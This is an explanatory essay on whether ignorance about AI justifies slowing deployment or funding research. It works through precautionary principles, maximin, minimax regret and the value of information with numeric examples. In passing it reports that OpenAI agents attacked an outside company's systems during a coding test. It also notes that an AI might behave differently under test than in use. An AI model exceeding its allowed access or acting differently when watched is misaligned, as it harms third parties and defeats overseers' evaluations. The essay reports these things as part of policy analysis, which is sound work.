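# When Ignorance About a Technology Justifies Slowing Its Deployment Rather Than Funding More Research

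## Two policies drawn from the same admission of ignorance

Governments and companies have to decide how widely to use a new technology before they know what harm it may do. They can hold it back until they know more, or allow its use while paying for research into its effects. Regulators have faced this choice over medicines, building methods and experiments on dangerous viruses, and economists study it as a problem of decision under uncertainty. It now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), because the companies that build the most capable systems admit that they do not fully understand them. Some people take that admission as a reason to slow deployment, and others as a reason to spend more on research while deployment continues.

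### What developers and scientists admit

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He explained that an ordinary program does what a programmer wrote into it, whereas the developers of a modern AI model choose only its general design and training data. Its internal mechanisms form during training, as billions of numbers that nobody sets by hand. When such a model summarises a financial document, its developers cannot say precisely why it chose one word over another.

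Like Amodei, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, states that "the inner workings of models remain poorly understood". It adds that a model's pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be after release. The report draws no policy from this, and describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early and waiting for proof both carry risks.

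Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a broader admission in September 2026, reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In a preview of the model GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two days later, he wrote that AI was becoming extremely capable and that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". The same article reports that every leading laboratory now has a team that tries to work out what its own AI is doing. So the industry already practises a version of the second policy, in which companies deploy their models and study them at the same time.

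### Slowing down, or studying while using

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants a different practice. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario it offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The plan calls for a deal between the major powers and a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look*. Several companies in several countries would build more capable systems gradually and disclose everything about them except the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work.

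Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the plan's six authors, told Axios that delay gives society "more time to prepare and more time to solve the various problems". The second benefit depends on researchers making progress, but governments could use the time to prepare for large job losses, for instance, even if researchers learned nothing new about how the models work. Kokotajlo, who told Semafor "We're not exactly de-growthers," does not want to give up the benefits of AI.

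Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, gives nearly the opposite advice. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a 2024 Project Syndicate commentary, he argued that a pause would delay benefits such as better cancer detection and new aids for disabled people. He preferred small-scale experiments that would expose harms while people could still limit the damage, and continual research to catch bad consequences as soon as they appear. He also wanted institutions to change so that society could back out of AI more easily if it had to.

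In the commentary, Gans allowed that a pause might be advisable. His position depends on what people would learn during it, and *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models that dependence mathematically. According to Economic Policy's plain-language summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, anyone who argues for a pause is making "a case for learning about those harms" while it lasts, and if no such learning is possible, there is little option but to go ahead unless one is very worried.

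The two proposals differ in what they would slow. The AI Futures Project wants to slow the development of more capable systems, while Gans's model is about adoption, the rate at which people put AI to use. Development and adoption are easy to confuse. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Gans treated this request to pause training as a call to pause adoption.

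The distinction affects both what people can learn and which harms they avoid. A company that withholds a finished system can still study it, while one that has stopped building can study only its older systems, which may have different faults. But withholding a system doesn't prevent harm that occurs before release. Axios reported that in July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked an outside company's systems while working on a coding test.

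Slowing deployment can mean delaying it, capping it or releasing a system in stages. A pause, or temporary halt, is the extreme form. Halting development also slows deployment, because a system must be built before it can be released.

### Why neither conclusion follows

People who admit ignorance about a technology can't conclude from that alone whether they should slow its deployment or fund more research. They also need some view of how likely harm is, how bad it would be, and what the chosen policy would achieve.

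People live with many things they understand only in outline. Amodei himself lists economies and the development of the human brain among them, and nobody proposes halting economic activity until economists can explain it. A lack of detailed understanding therefore cannot be enough to justify a halt, but it isn't reassuring either. Project Syndicate's commentary cites Thomas Midgley, who invented a lead additive that made car engines run better and Freon, which made modern refrigeration possible. The additive poisoned people, Freon damaged the ozone layer, and governments eventually banned both.

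The history of technology does not settle how often things go wrong either. Gans writes in the commentary that economists generally believe most new technologies do more good than harm, but Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argued in their 2023 book *Power and Progress* that the bad outcome has been more common.

Someone who wants to slow deployment assumes that people will use the extra time to learn or prepare, and that this will be worth more than the benefits they give up. Someone who wants deployment to continue alongside research assumes that the research will find any serious harm early enough, and that society will then be able to stop or repair it. These assumptions may all be reasonable, but they go beyond admitting that AI is poorly understood.

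The two policies are also compatible. A government or company can put money, skilled people and computing power into research while slowing deployment, though people then go without the benefits for longer. Several of the people who admit ignorance propose doing both.

In 2025 Amodei expected interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to become a reliable way to diagnose faults within five to ten years. He also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, well before the research was ready. So he asked for more research and for chip export controls that might give democracies a one- or two-year lead over their rivals. They could use part of that lead to let interpretability catch up. At that time he favoured light disclosure rules. In a later essay he wrote that the risks had clearly arrived, and he called for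 binding regulation modelled on aviation rules.

OpenAI has taken a similar position. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the company will continue its technical work on safety and will slow or stop development or deployment when its safeguards fall short. This is a company describing its own intentions, but there is one precedent, since OpenAI slowed its most advanced training to improve security after the July attack.

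Even the policies proposed by the AI Futures Project and Gans overlap. The slowdown in *AI 2040* is partly meant to give researchers time, and Gans's small-scale experiments would in effect cap deployment while they run. Much of their disagreement is about how much to slow down and for how long.

### Putting numbers on the choice

A small example makes the missing assumptions easier to see. Suppose a technology brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods, measured in billions of dollars or any other unit that lets us add up benefits and harms. There is a 15% chance that the technology is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 50 in each period of use. One period of use is then worth 10 if the technology is harmless and 10 − 50 = −40 if it is harmful.

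The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, with each result weighted by its probability. For one period of deployment it is

0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−40) = 8.5 − 6 = 2.5.

A shorter calculation gives the same answer. The benefit of 10 comes whether or not damage occurs, and the expected damage is 15% of 50, or 7.5, so the expected value is 10 − 7.5 = 2.5. Gans's model has the same form, a benefit minus the probability of damage times its size. The 2.5 is an average across a large number of technologies like this one, and no single period yields it.

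On these figures, deployment is slightly better than no deployment. If the chance of harm were 25%, the expected damage would be 12.5 and each period of use would lose 2.5 on average. The break-even point is 20%. Two people could agree completely about what scientists do not understand and still disagree about deployment, because one puts the chance of harm at 15% and the other at 25%. Neither could persuade the other by repeating that the technology is poorly understood.

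Evidence might help decide between the two policies. The probability of harm before seeing new evidence is the prior, here 15%, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. Suppose a research programme has an even chance of exposing the harm if there is one, and never raises a false alarm. If it finds harm, the posterior is 100%, and stopping is clearly right.

If the research finds nothing, the probability of harm falls from 15% to about 8%. Of 200 technologies of this kind, 30 would be harmful, and the research would expose 15 of those. The remaining 185 would get a clean result, though 15 of them would still be harmful. At this lower probability, the expected value of a period of use rises from 2.5 to about 5.9. A clean result is reassuring only to the extent that the research could have found the harm. If the research had no chance of finding it, the probability would still be 15%.

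The example gives later benefits and harms the same weight as earlier ones, so two periods of deployment at 2.5 each are worth 5 in total. People often give later ones less weight, and the discount rate is the yearly rate at which that weight falls. At 5% a year, a benefit of 10 a year from now counts for about 9.5 today. Discounting would usually weaken the case for delay, because the lost benefits come first and the advantage of knowing more comes later.

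In the example, keeping the technology out of use for the first period gives up an expected 2.5. If nobody learns or prepares anything in that time, people face the same choice in the second period and have lost the 2.5. If research costs 1, the first period is worth 2.5 with deployment alone, 1.5 with deployment and research, and −1 with research alone. Judged only on the first period, the best policy is to deploy without doing research. The case for any other policy has to rest on what people will know by the second period and what they will still be able to do about it. That depends on five questions.

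1. How likely is it that a research finding would change the decision about deployment?
2. Can people undo deployment if the technology turns out to be harmful, and at what cost?
3. Can researchers find the harms by study, or do the harms show up only once the technology is in wide use?
4. How likely is research to reveal a harm within the time that a delay would provide?
5. How bad could the harm be?

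## Kinds of ignorance, and which of them call for caution by themselves

A doctor who says that nobody fully understands a drug could mean several things. Perhaps nobody knows how it works in the body, which is ignorance of the mechanism. Perhaps doctors lack good figures on how often it injures patients. They may have so little evidence that they can defend only a wide range of probabilities, which economists call ambiguity. Or the drug may cause kinds of injury that nobody has thought of, so the list of possible outcomes is incomplete.

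Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has names for some of these situations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses "risk" for cases in which people know the possible outcomes and can give each a probability. It uses "uncertainty" where they know the outcomes but have no precise probabilities, and "ignorance", in a narrow sense, where they do not know all the outcomes. These categories do not depend on whether people understand what causes the outcomes. An insurer, for example, can estimate the probability of a house fire from how often houses burn down, without knowing the chemistry of fire.

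Admissions about AI also differ in what they concern. Amodei's was about the mechanism, and Altman's was about the outcomes.

### Medicines that worked before anyone could explain them

The argument that we should slow a technology because we do not know how it works would have kept general anaesthetics out of hospitals to this day, leaving surgeons to operate on conscious patients. William Morton demonstrated ether in 1846, and its use spread quickly. According to *From molecule to oblivion*, a 2023 review, researchers presumed for roughly a century that anaesthetics acted on the fatty molecules in cell membranes. Later work pointed to proteins instead, probably receptors on nerve cells. *General Anesthetic Actions on GABAA Receptors* noted in 2010 that, after more than 160 years of routine use, specialists did not agree on what defines the anaesthetised state. In 2024 *Touch, light, wounding*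 still described the mechanism as unclear.

Lithium is a common treatment for bipolar disorder. Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, recounts that the Australian psychiatrist John Cade tried it on about a dozen patients with mania because of a theory about uric acid that was completely false. Meanwhile, cardiologists recommended lithium chloride as a salty-tasting substitute for heart patients who had to avoid ordinary salt, and a wave of fatal poisonings followed. The drug left the American market in 1949. According to *Chronic Lithium Intoxication*, regulators approved it for mood disorders in 1970, once doctors could monitor its level in a patient's blood.

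Lithium became usable when doctors could measure its level in the blood. The Danish psychiatrist Mogens Schou found in dogs that it was safe as long as that level stayed within a certain range, and a new laboratory technique made the level easy to check. Belmaker reports that researchers still have no proven mechanism for how lithium works. The heart patients died because their doctors did not know the safe dose, and researchers could find that dose without learning what lithium does in the brain.

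These cases count against the idea that ignorance of mechanism alone justifies slowing deployment. They are weaker evidence that such ignorance doesn't matter, because people cite ether and lithium, which turned out to be useful, and rarely mention the unexplained remedies that doctors gave up. Understanding the mechanism can also become important when direct evidence conflicts. Some studies suggest that anaesthetics damage the developing brain and others that they protect it, and *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* argues that researchers need to understand the molecular mechanisms to make sense of the contradiction.

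### When trials can stand in for an explanation

A trial can replace an explanation of how a treatment works because it shows directly how often the treatment helps and harms. But the economist Charles Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, describes several reasons why the results may not apply to people outside the trial. The people in the trial may differ from those who receive the treatment later. The trial may be too short to observe the outcome that matters, so researchers measure, for example, cholesterol instead of heart attacks. Trials are also small. A company seeking approval in the United States typically tests a drug on two or three thousand people, although millions may eventually take it.

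Suppose a drug kills one patient in 10,000. There is a 74% chance that nobody in a trial of 3,000 people will die from it, but if a million people then take the drug, about 100 will die from it. Researchers who understood the mechanism might have known which patients to watch.

AI is easier to test than a drug in one respect, because a company can run a model through a very large number of tasks. But those tasks may not resemble real use. Once a company releases a general-purpose system, people ask it to do things the testers never tried and connect it to tools that did not exist during testing. The company also replaces the model with new versions, and evidence about the old one may not apply to them. This helps explain why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about pre-release tests.

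An AI system could also behave differently under test than in ordinary use, if something in its input distinguishes the two and its training has led it to respond differently to them. This problem has no close parallel in medicine, where lithium has the same effect on a kidney whether or not the patient is in a trial. If a harmful system passes every test that a harmless one would pass, more tests of the same kind add no information, and the 15% chance of harm in the running example is still 15% after a thousand clean results.

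Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it become stronger. Extending test results to new conditions requires strong assumptions, and knowledge of the mechanism is one of the few things that could support them. Ignorance of mechanism therefore matters more for AI than it did for ether. It matters because it leaves people unsure how often harm will occur, which anyone arguing for slowing deployment also has to address.

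### Unknown rates and unknown probabilities

Uncertainty about how often harm occurs does not by itself favour caution, at least over a single period. Suppose experts think technologies like the one in the example are harmful either 5% or 25% of the time, and consider the two rates equally likely. A period of deployment is worth 7.5 at the lower rate and −2.5 at the higher one. The average is 2.5, the same as if the chance of harm were known to be 15%. Learning the true rate would be useful, because at 25% it would be better not to deploy the technology, but this supports delay only if somebody is going to find out the rate.

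Many people would refuse a gamble worth 2.5 on average if they might lose 40. This is reasonable, but it is not a response to ignorance, since they could feel the same if a century of records put the chance of that loss at 15%. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* calls this attitude risk-avoidance and distinguishes it from ambiguity-aversion. An ambiguity-averse person lacks precise probabilities, so decides as if the true ones were unfavourable.

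Ambiguity aversion does lead from ignorance to caution, but only if the range of estimates for the chance of harm extends past the break-even point of 20%. If experts can agree only that the chance lies between 5% and 40%, an ambiguity-averse person acts as if it were 40%. A period of use would then lose 10, so they don't deploy the technology. If the range is 5% to 18%, they deploy it, because even at 18% a period of use is worth 1.

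One way to avoid ambiguity is to give every outcome an equal chance when there is no information. In the example, this would put the chance of harm at 50%, and a period of use would lose 15 on average. But someone who split the harmless case into large and small benefits would put the chance of harm at a third, despite having the same information. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the criticism that such figures create an "illusion of control".

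### Weak and strong precautionary principles

Precautionary principles are the best-known attempt to justify caution without first establishing how likely harm is. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This principle is weak because it removes one excuse for doing nothing but doesn't specify which measure to choose.

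In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) regards weak versions of the principle as truisms, but useful ones. They help answer people who demand certainty, such as the nearly one-fifth of Americans who agreed in a survey that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure there was a problem. To apply them, Sunstein would match the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence telling the public about the risk, and still stronger evidence regulation. On this approach, ignorance alone is a better reason to fund research than to delay a technology.

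Strong versions of the precautionary principle demand more. The *World Charter for Nature*, which the United Nations adopted in 1982, states that where the possible adverse effects of a risky activity "are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists drew up in 1998, puts the burden of proof on those who propose an activity. The strictest version in Richard Stewart's classification, which Sunstein quotes, would prohibit any activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless its supporters can show that it presents no appreciable risk.

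Of these, the Charter's rule is closest to the argument for holding AI back because people do not understand it. The Charter is about nature, but a similar rule for medicine would have stopped doctors from using ether as an anesthetic in 1846.

### Preparing for the worst case

Maximin is the more exact rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the one-period example, full deployment could lose 40 and any partial deployment could lose a smaller amount, while no deployment always gives 0. Maximin therefore rules out any deployment. This result doesn't depend on the 15%, and it would be the same if the possible benefit were 10,000 and the possible loss were 1.

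As a general rule that is hard to defend. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them as follows:

- People cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or can know it only very insecurely.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
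- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner uses insurance as an everyday example. A household pays a premium it will hardly miss to protect itself against a loss it could not bear.

The running example does not meet these conditions, because it gives a probability and people presumably care about a benefit of 10. With AI, the condition about gains is probably the hardest to satisfy, since many people who want deployment expect large gains from it. Someone who fears a catastrophe could answer that no gain would make up for it. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition as the claim that some outcomes are too bad for any benefit to outweigh. That claim is a value judgement, so ignorance cannot establish it, however great the ignorance is.

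The condition about realistic outcomes also requires some knowledge. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster points out that people should not take precautions against "any dreamed-up catastrophe, however fanciful". Somebody has to give reasons to think the catastrophe could happen.

The philosopher of science Daniel Steel objects in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution requires giving up very little and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, many other decision rules also support taking it. The rules lead to different choices when the precaution requires giving up a lot, and Gardiner's conditions give little guidance about which rule to follow in those cases.

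### Caution has unknown risks too

Sunstein's main objection to strong precautionary principles is that they forbid everything. Regulating and not regulating can both create risks to health or the environment, so a principle that rules out every step with a possible risk rules out both, along with anything in between. He thinks people fail to notice this because they see only some of the risks. For instance, they mind losses more than missed gains, and worry more about unfamiliar dangers than about familiar ones that are statistically larger. A hospital that refuses an AI system for reading scans avoids the system's unknown errors, but its patients remain exposed to the errors that radiologists already make.

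Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein is attacking an extreme version of the precautionary principle, since most formulations apply only to severe dangers. Steel does not think this threshold is enough, because a precaution's side effects may also be severe enough to meet it. His answer relies on proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the severity and plausibility of the threat. He divides it into two requirements. Consistency means the principle that justifies a precaution must not also be grounds for rejecting it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

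Steel applies this to climate change, which could plausibly be catastrophic for many millions of people. An effective carbon tax would lower world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050, which he does not consider a catastrophe. A rule that requires action against plausible catastrophes therefore supports the tax and gives no reason to avoid it. The same rule would support slowing AI if deployment could plausibly lead to a catastrophe and slowing could not. If slowing could also plausibly lead to one, the rule would support both slowing and not slowing, and the case for slowing would fail on consistency. Efficiency would favour a staged release over a halt if it prevented the catastrophe equally well.

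A review of Steel's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says that he leaves "catastrophe" vague and does not explain how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. This is a serious problem for applying his principle to AI, because two people could accept the principle and still disagree about whether a ten-year delay in medical progress would be a catastrophe.

Steel also argues from history, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that governments have often responded late to early warnings, causing serious and lasting harm. When he looked at supposed examples of excessive precaution, he found that governments had often imposed no regulation, or only mild measures that they could easily reverse, such as an American warning label on products containing saccharin. If regulators do tend to act too late, a principle that pushes them towards caution would correct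 the error. But this argument relies on knowledge of regulators' track record, not on ignorance alone.

### Deploying to one fifth

Manski suggests using a new treatment on part of the population. He imagines a fatal disease with two possible treatments. One works, but nobody knows which. An agency that gives everyone the same treatment will save everybody or nobody. If it gives each treatment to half the population, it is certain to save half. Manski thinks a reasonable person could defend either policy.

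To decide how many people should receive a new treatment, he uses a rule called minimax regret. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result available, and the rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Like maximin, the rule needs no probabilities, but it counts the benefits people miss as well as the damage they suffer.

Let x be the share of full deployment in the one-period example. If the technology is harmless, full deployment would have been best, and the regret is the missed benefit, 10(1 − x). If it is harmful, no deployment would have been best, and the regret is 40x. Raising x reduces the regret in the harmless case and increases it in the harmful case, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

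10(1 − x) = 40x, which gives x = 10/50 = 1/5.

Manski's general formula takes the new treatment's best possible value minus the old treatment's value, and divides that by the difference between the new treatment's best and worst possible values. Here that gives (10 − 0) / (10 − (−40)), which is again one fifth.

| Deployment | Result if harmless | Result if harmful | Largest regret | Expected value at 15% |
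|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| One fifth | 2 | −8 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Full | 10 | −40 | 40 | 2.5 |

Maximin selects no deployment, minimax regret selects one-fifth deployment, and expected value selects full deployment. People who follow different rules can therefore make different choices even if they agree on every number in the table.

The answer of one fifth assumes that damage rises in proportion to use. Manski gives carbon emissions as a case where partial use does not contain the harm, because emissions anywhere affect the climate everywhere. If, in the example, any deployment of a harmful technology caused the full damage of 50, even a small release would risk a regret of 40 or more, compared with at most 10 for no release. The minimax-regret choice would then be no deployment. Partial deployment could suit an AI system whose mistakes affect only its users, but it would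 offer much less protection against a system that a few criminals could use to attack anyone.

The rule also ignores evidence about probabilities. It gives one fifth whether the chance of harm is 1% or 60%, so it makes most sense when people have no such evidence. Some will also find it unfair to treat people in the same position differently. Manski accepts that democracies usually avoid this, but notes that they already choose people at random for jury service and tax audits.

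The initial share does not depend on any prospect of learning, but the planner can recalculate it if early use reveals something. Manski illustrates this with a school district that adds a summer programme before high school. Pupils on the old curriculum complete 2.7 years of high school on average, while the average under the new one could be anywhere from 0 to 4. The district starts by assigning 32.5% of pupils to the new curriculum, then raises the share to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100% as good results arrive. Adjusting the share this way works only when the effects show up among early users.

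### Which kinds are enough

Of the four kinds of ignorance, ambiguity offers the strongest case for caution even when delay would teach us nothing. It justifies caution only if the range of plausible probabilities extends past the break-even point, the harm is serious and realistic, and holding back isn't comparably dangerous. How much caution it justifies then depends on the decision rule. Nobody has shown that a rational person must accept either maximin or minimax regret, so someone who prefers to act on a best guess of 15% can deploy without making a logical error.

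Ignorance of the possible outcomes gives less support for caution on its own, although it sounds more alarming. Maximin requires a worst outcome to compare, and Manski's formula requires limits on what could happen. If the worst result in the example were −400 instead of −40, the minimax-regret share would fall from 20% to about 2%, and with no limit on the loss it would shrink towards zero. But unforeseen outcomes may also include benefits, and if those have no limit either, the formula gives no answer.

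A supporter of caution can reply that people have long experience of living without the technology and know roughly how bad that is. This is a sensible reason for introducing unfamiliar things gradually, though it is weaker when present conditions are dangerous or changing fast. The argument is much stronger if people are likely to discover the missing outcomes while they can still act on them, especially when deployment would be irreversible and waiting has what economists call quasi-option value. It then depends on the assumption that people will learn enough in time, as well as on their present ignorance.

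Ignorance of how a technology works, or of how often it causes harm, justifies delay only if people would learn something useful in the meantime or use the time to prepare in other ways. Surgeons in 1846 would have gained nothing by putting ether aside until somebody explained how it worked, because no explanation was coming in their lifetimes. But they could have learned a good deal about safe doses within a few months, and a short delay to do so might have been worthwhile if the findings had changed how they used ether.

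## What research is worth to a decision

A surgeon in 1846 who learned the safe dose of ether would have given some patients less of it. Decision theorists measure the worth of a finding by how it changes choices like this. They call the expected gain from choosing after learning something, instead of before, the value of information. It has the same units as a technology's benefits and damage, so people can compare it with the price of research and the losses from delay.

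### Perfect and imperfect answers

In the running example, one period of deployment without further knowledge is worth 2.5. Suppose that before deployment, people could find out for certain whether the technology was harmful. There is an 85% chance that the answer would be "harmless", and they would deploy the technology and gain 10. Otherwise they would keep it out of use and get 0. The expected value of choosing after the answer is

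0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 0 = 8.5.

The answer is therefore worth 8.5 − 2.5 = 6. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, called this quantity the expected value of perfect information. They also calculated it as the expected loss from the choice people would make without the answer. Here that choice is deployment, which loses 40 if the technology is harmful and nothing otherwise. The chance of harm is 15%, so the expected loss is 0.15 × 40 = 6. The 40 is also the regret in Manski's minimax-regret rule, but here it is weighted by its probability.

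In a 1966 paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard imagined buying the answer from a clairvoyant. He compared the clairvoyant to the Carnot engine, an ideal heat engine that engineers use as a benchmark for real ones. No real study can be worth more than the clairvoyant's answer, so 6 is the most anyone should pay for research on this question. If a research programme would cost 7, a decision-maker can reject it without examining its methods.

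Real research is usually imperfect. The programme described earlier, which exposes half of harmful technologies and raises no false alarms, has a 7.5% chance of finding harm. Finding it would save people a loss of 40, so the programme is worth 3. A clean result adds nothing, because people would deploy the technology anyway. If the programme costs 1, its expected net gain, as Raiffa and Schlaifer called it, is 2. Any further research could be worth at most the remaining 3.

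Raiffa and Schlaifer defined the value of information as a gain in expected utility, where utility measures how strongly a person prefers an outcome. Howard defined it as the highest price a person should pay for the information. The definitions agree in the example, which treats every unit of benefit or damage as equally important. They can differ for people who dislike risk, and *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against using the utility measure for comparisons between decisions when attitudes to risk matter.

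### Findings that would not change the choice

Even accurate research is worth nothing to a decision if none of its possible results would change that decision. Suppose a study raises an alarm about half of harmful technologies and 40% of harmless ones. An alarm would raise the probability of harm from 15% to 18%, and a clean result would lower it to 13%. Both figures are below the break-even point of 20%, so people would deploy the technology whatever the study found.

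If the study raised false alarms for only 10% of harmless technologies, the probability of harm after an alarm would be 47%, and people would stop. The study would then be worth 2.15, the gain of 3 from catching harmful technologies minus the loss of 0.85 from giving up harmless ones.

The value of a perfect answer also depends on what people believe beforehand.

| Chance of harm | Best choice without the answer | Value of that choice | Value of choosing after the answer | Value of the answer |
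|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Deploy | 9.5 | 9.9 | 0.4 |
| 15% | Deploy | 2.5 | 8.5 | 6 |
| 20% | Either | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 25% | Do not deploy | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 90% | Do not deploy | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Learning the answer is worth most when the estimated probability is at the break-even point, where people are least sure what to do. Estimates of 15% and 25%, on either side of that point, lead to opposite choices, but both justify spending a lot on research. Someone who is nearly sure either way should spend little.

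People can't decide how much to spend on research without saying how likely they think harm is, a point Raiffa and Schlaifer insisted on. The results of a large study may outweigh whatever people believed before, but nobody has those results when deciding whether to pay for the study. That decision rests on their prior estimate of how likely harm is, even if they would like better evidence for it.

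The size of a gap in knowledge is a poor guide to the value of filling it. In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anywhere from 0 to 2. The range for the rival bid is only twice as wide, but knowing that bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the costs. A company that knows the rival's bid can bid just below it, or stay out if the price is too low. Knowing its own costs would help it much less. Similarly, researchers could learn a great deal about why an AI model chooses one word over another without finding anything that affects whether a company should release the model.

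An answer is also worthless if it comes too late to affect the choice. Over two periods, a perfect answer before deployment is worth 12, or 6 for each period. If it comes after the first period, it is worth 6 if people can still withdraw the technology and nothing if they cannot. Postponing the irreversible step avoids this loss, and the gain from postponing is called the quasi-option value. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that it is distinct from the value of information but limited by it.

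### Why free information should not make people worse off

The value of information has been zero or more in every case so far. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds for anyone who maximises expected utility, as long as the information is free. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof.

An option's score for a possible finding is the probability of that finding multiplied by the option's expected value given the finding. In the running example, if the research always gives the right answer, deployment scores −6 for the finding "harmful" (15% of −40) and 8.5 for "harmless" (85% of 10). Not deploying scores 0 for both.

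Someone who chooses before the research must take the same option for both findings. They can have −6 + 8.5 = 2.5 by deploying, or 0 by not deploying. Someone who chooses afterwards can take the better option for each finding and gets 0 + 8.5 = 8.5. If f(j, k) is the score of option j for finding k, the general result is

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

Choosing after the research is worth at least as much as choosing before it, because a person who has the finding can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. The two are worth the same only when the same option is best for every finding.

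Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer's puzzle about why it is better to act on more evidence. Ramsey had already proved a version of Good's result in the 1920s, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey 1990), a note that stayed unpublished for decades after he died. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

The theorem holds only under certain conditions. One is that research leaves the world and the available options as they were. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this condition with an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until they need it, but he lights it beforehand to make sure it is dry. A laboratory that makes a virus more infectious to study it may cause the outbreak the research was meant to prevent, and OpenAI's July 2026 coding test did harm outside the company before anyone could use the results.

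The proof also assumes that people will interpret the finding correctly and then choose the best option. Skyrms gives the example of a compulsive loser who understands the evidence perfectly and then picks the worst option. Governments and companies can fail less dramatically, such as by dismissing a well-founded warning.

The theorem also depends on the theory of choice, and it fails in evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what choosing it would indicate about the world. Skyrms shows this with a version of Newcomb's problem, in which an experimenter has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicted that you would take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. If she offers a free look inside the closed box, an evidential decision theorist will refuse, because they would take both boxes after looking, which is evidence that the closed box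 is empty. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* also rejects the theorem's general conclusion and examines the proof's assumptions.

The maximin rule, which judges options only by their worst outcomes, is a more practical exception for technology policy. Someone who follows it avoids any loss by not deploying the technology. Even if research could tell them for certain whether the technology is safe, their worst outcome would still be 0, so the research is worth nothing to them. People who take the strictest precautionary view therefore have no reason, under their own rule, to fund research that might show the technology to be safe.

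### Buying an answer with money and time

Research takes time, and people may have to decide before it is finished. The formula below is a simple illustration of how money and time combine. It was made for the running example and does not come from the literature.

Suppose people will commit themselves irreversibly to deployment after T years, unless research shows by then that the technology is harmful. Research has a constant chance of producing a perfect answer in any short interval, at a rate of r a year. This rate is the research speed. If T is divided into n short intervals, the chance of an answer in each is about rT/n, and the chance of having no answer by the end is (1 − rT/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−rT), where exp is the exponential function. The chance q of an answer before the commitment is therefore

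q = 1 − exp(−rT).

A perfect answer is worth 6 for one period of deployment, so the research is worth 6q before subtracting its costs.

| Research speed r | Time left T | Chance of an answer q | Value 6q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 a year | 1 year | 0.18 | 1.1 |
| 0.4 a year | 1 year | 0.33 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 a year | 2 years | 0.33 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 a year | 2 years | 0.55 | 3.3 |

Doubling the research speed has the same effect as doubling the time, because q depends only on their product. Either change raises q by 15 percentage points. Doubling both raises it by 37 points, more than the 30 points from adding the two separate gains.

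Calculus shows when this happens. The gain in q from slightly faster research is T exp(−rT), and the gain from slightly more time is r exp(−rT). To see how one affects the other, differentiate q with respect to both r and T:

∂²q/∂r∂T = exp(−rT)(1 − rT).

When rT is below 1, more time makes extra funding more useful, and vice versa. When rT is above 1, more of either makes extra amounts of the other less useful. At rT = 1, the chance of an answer is already 63%.

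When research is already fast, speeding it up further and allowing more time can replace each other. For example, if r is 1 a year and there are two years left, q is 86%. Doubling either the speed or the time raises q to 98%, and doubling both raises it to just under 100%. A government that has already paid for the faster research therefore gains almost nothing from a longer delay.

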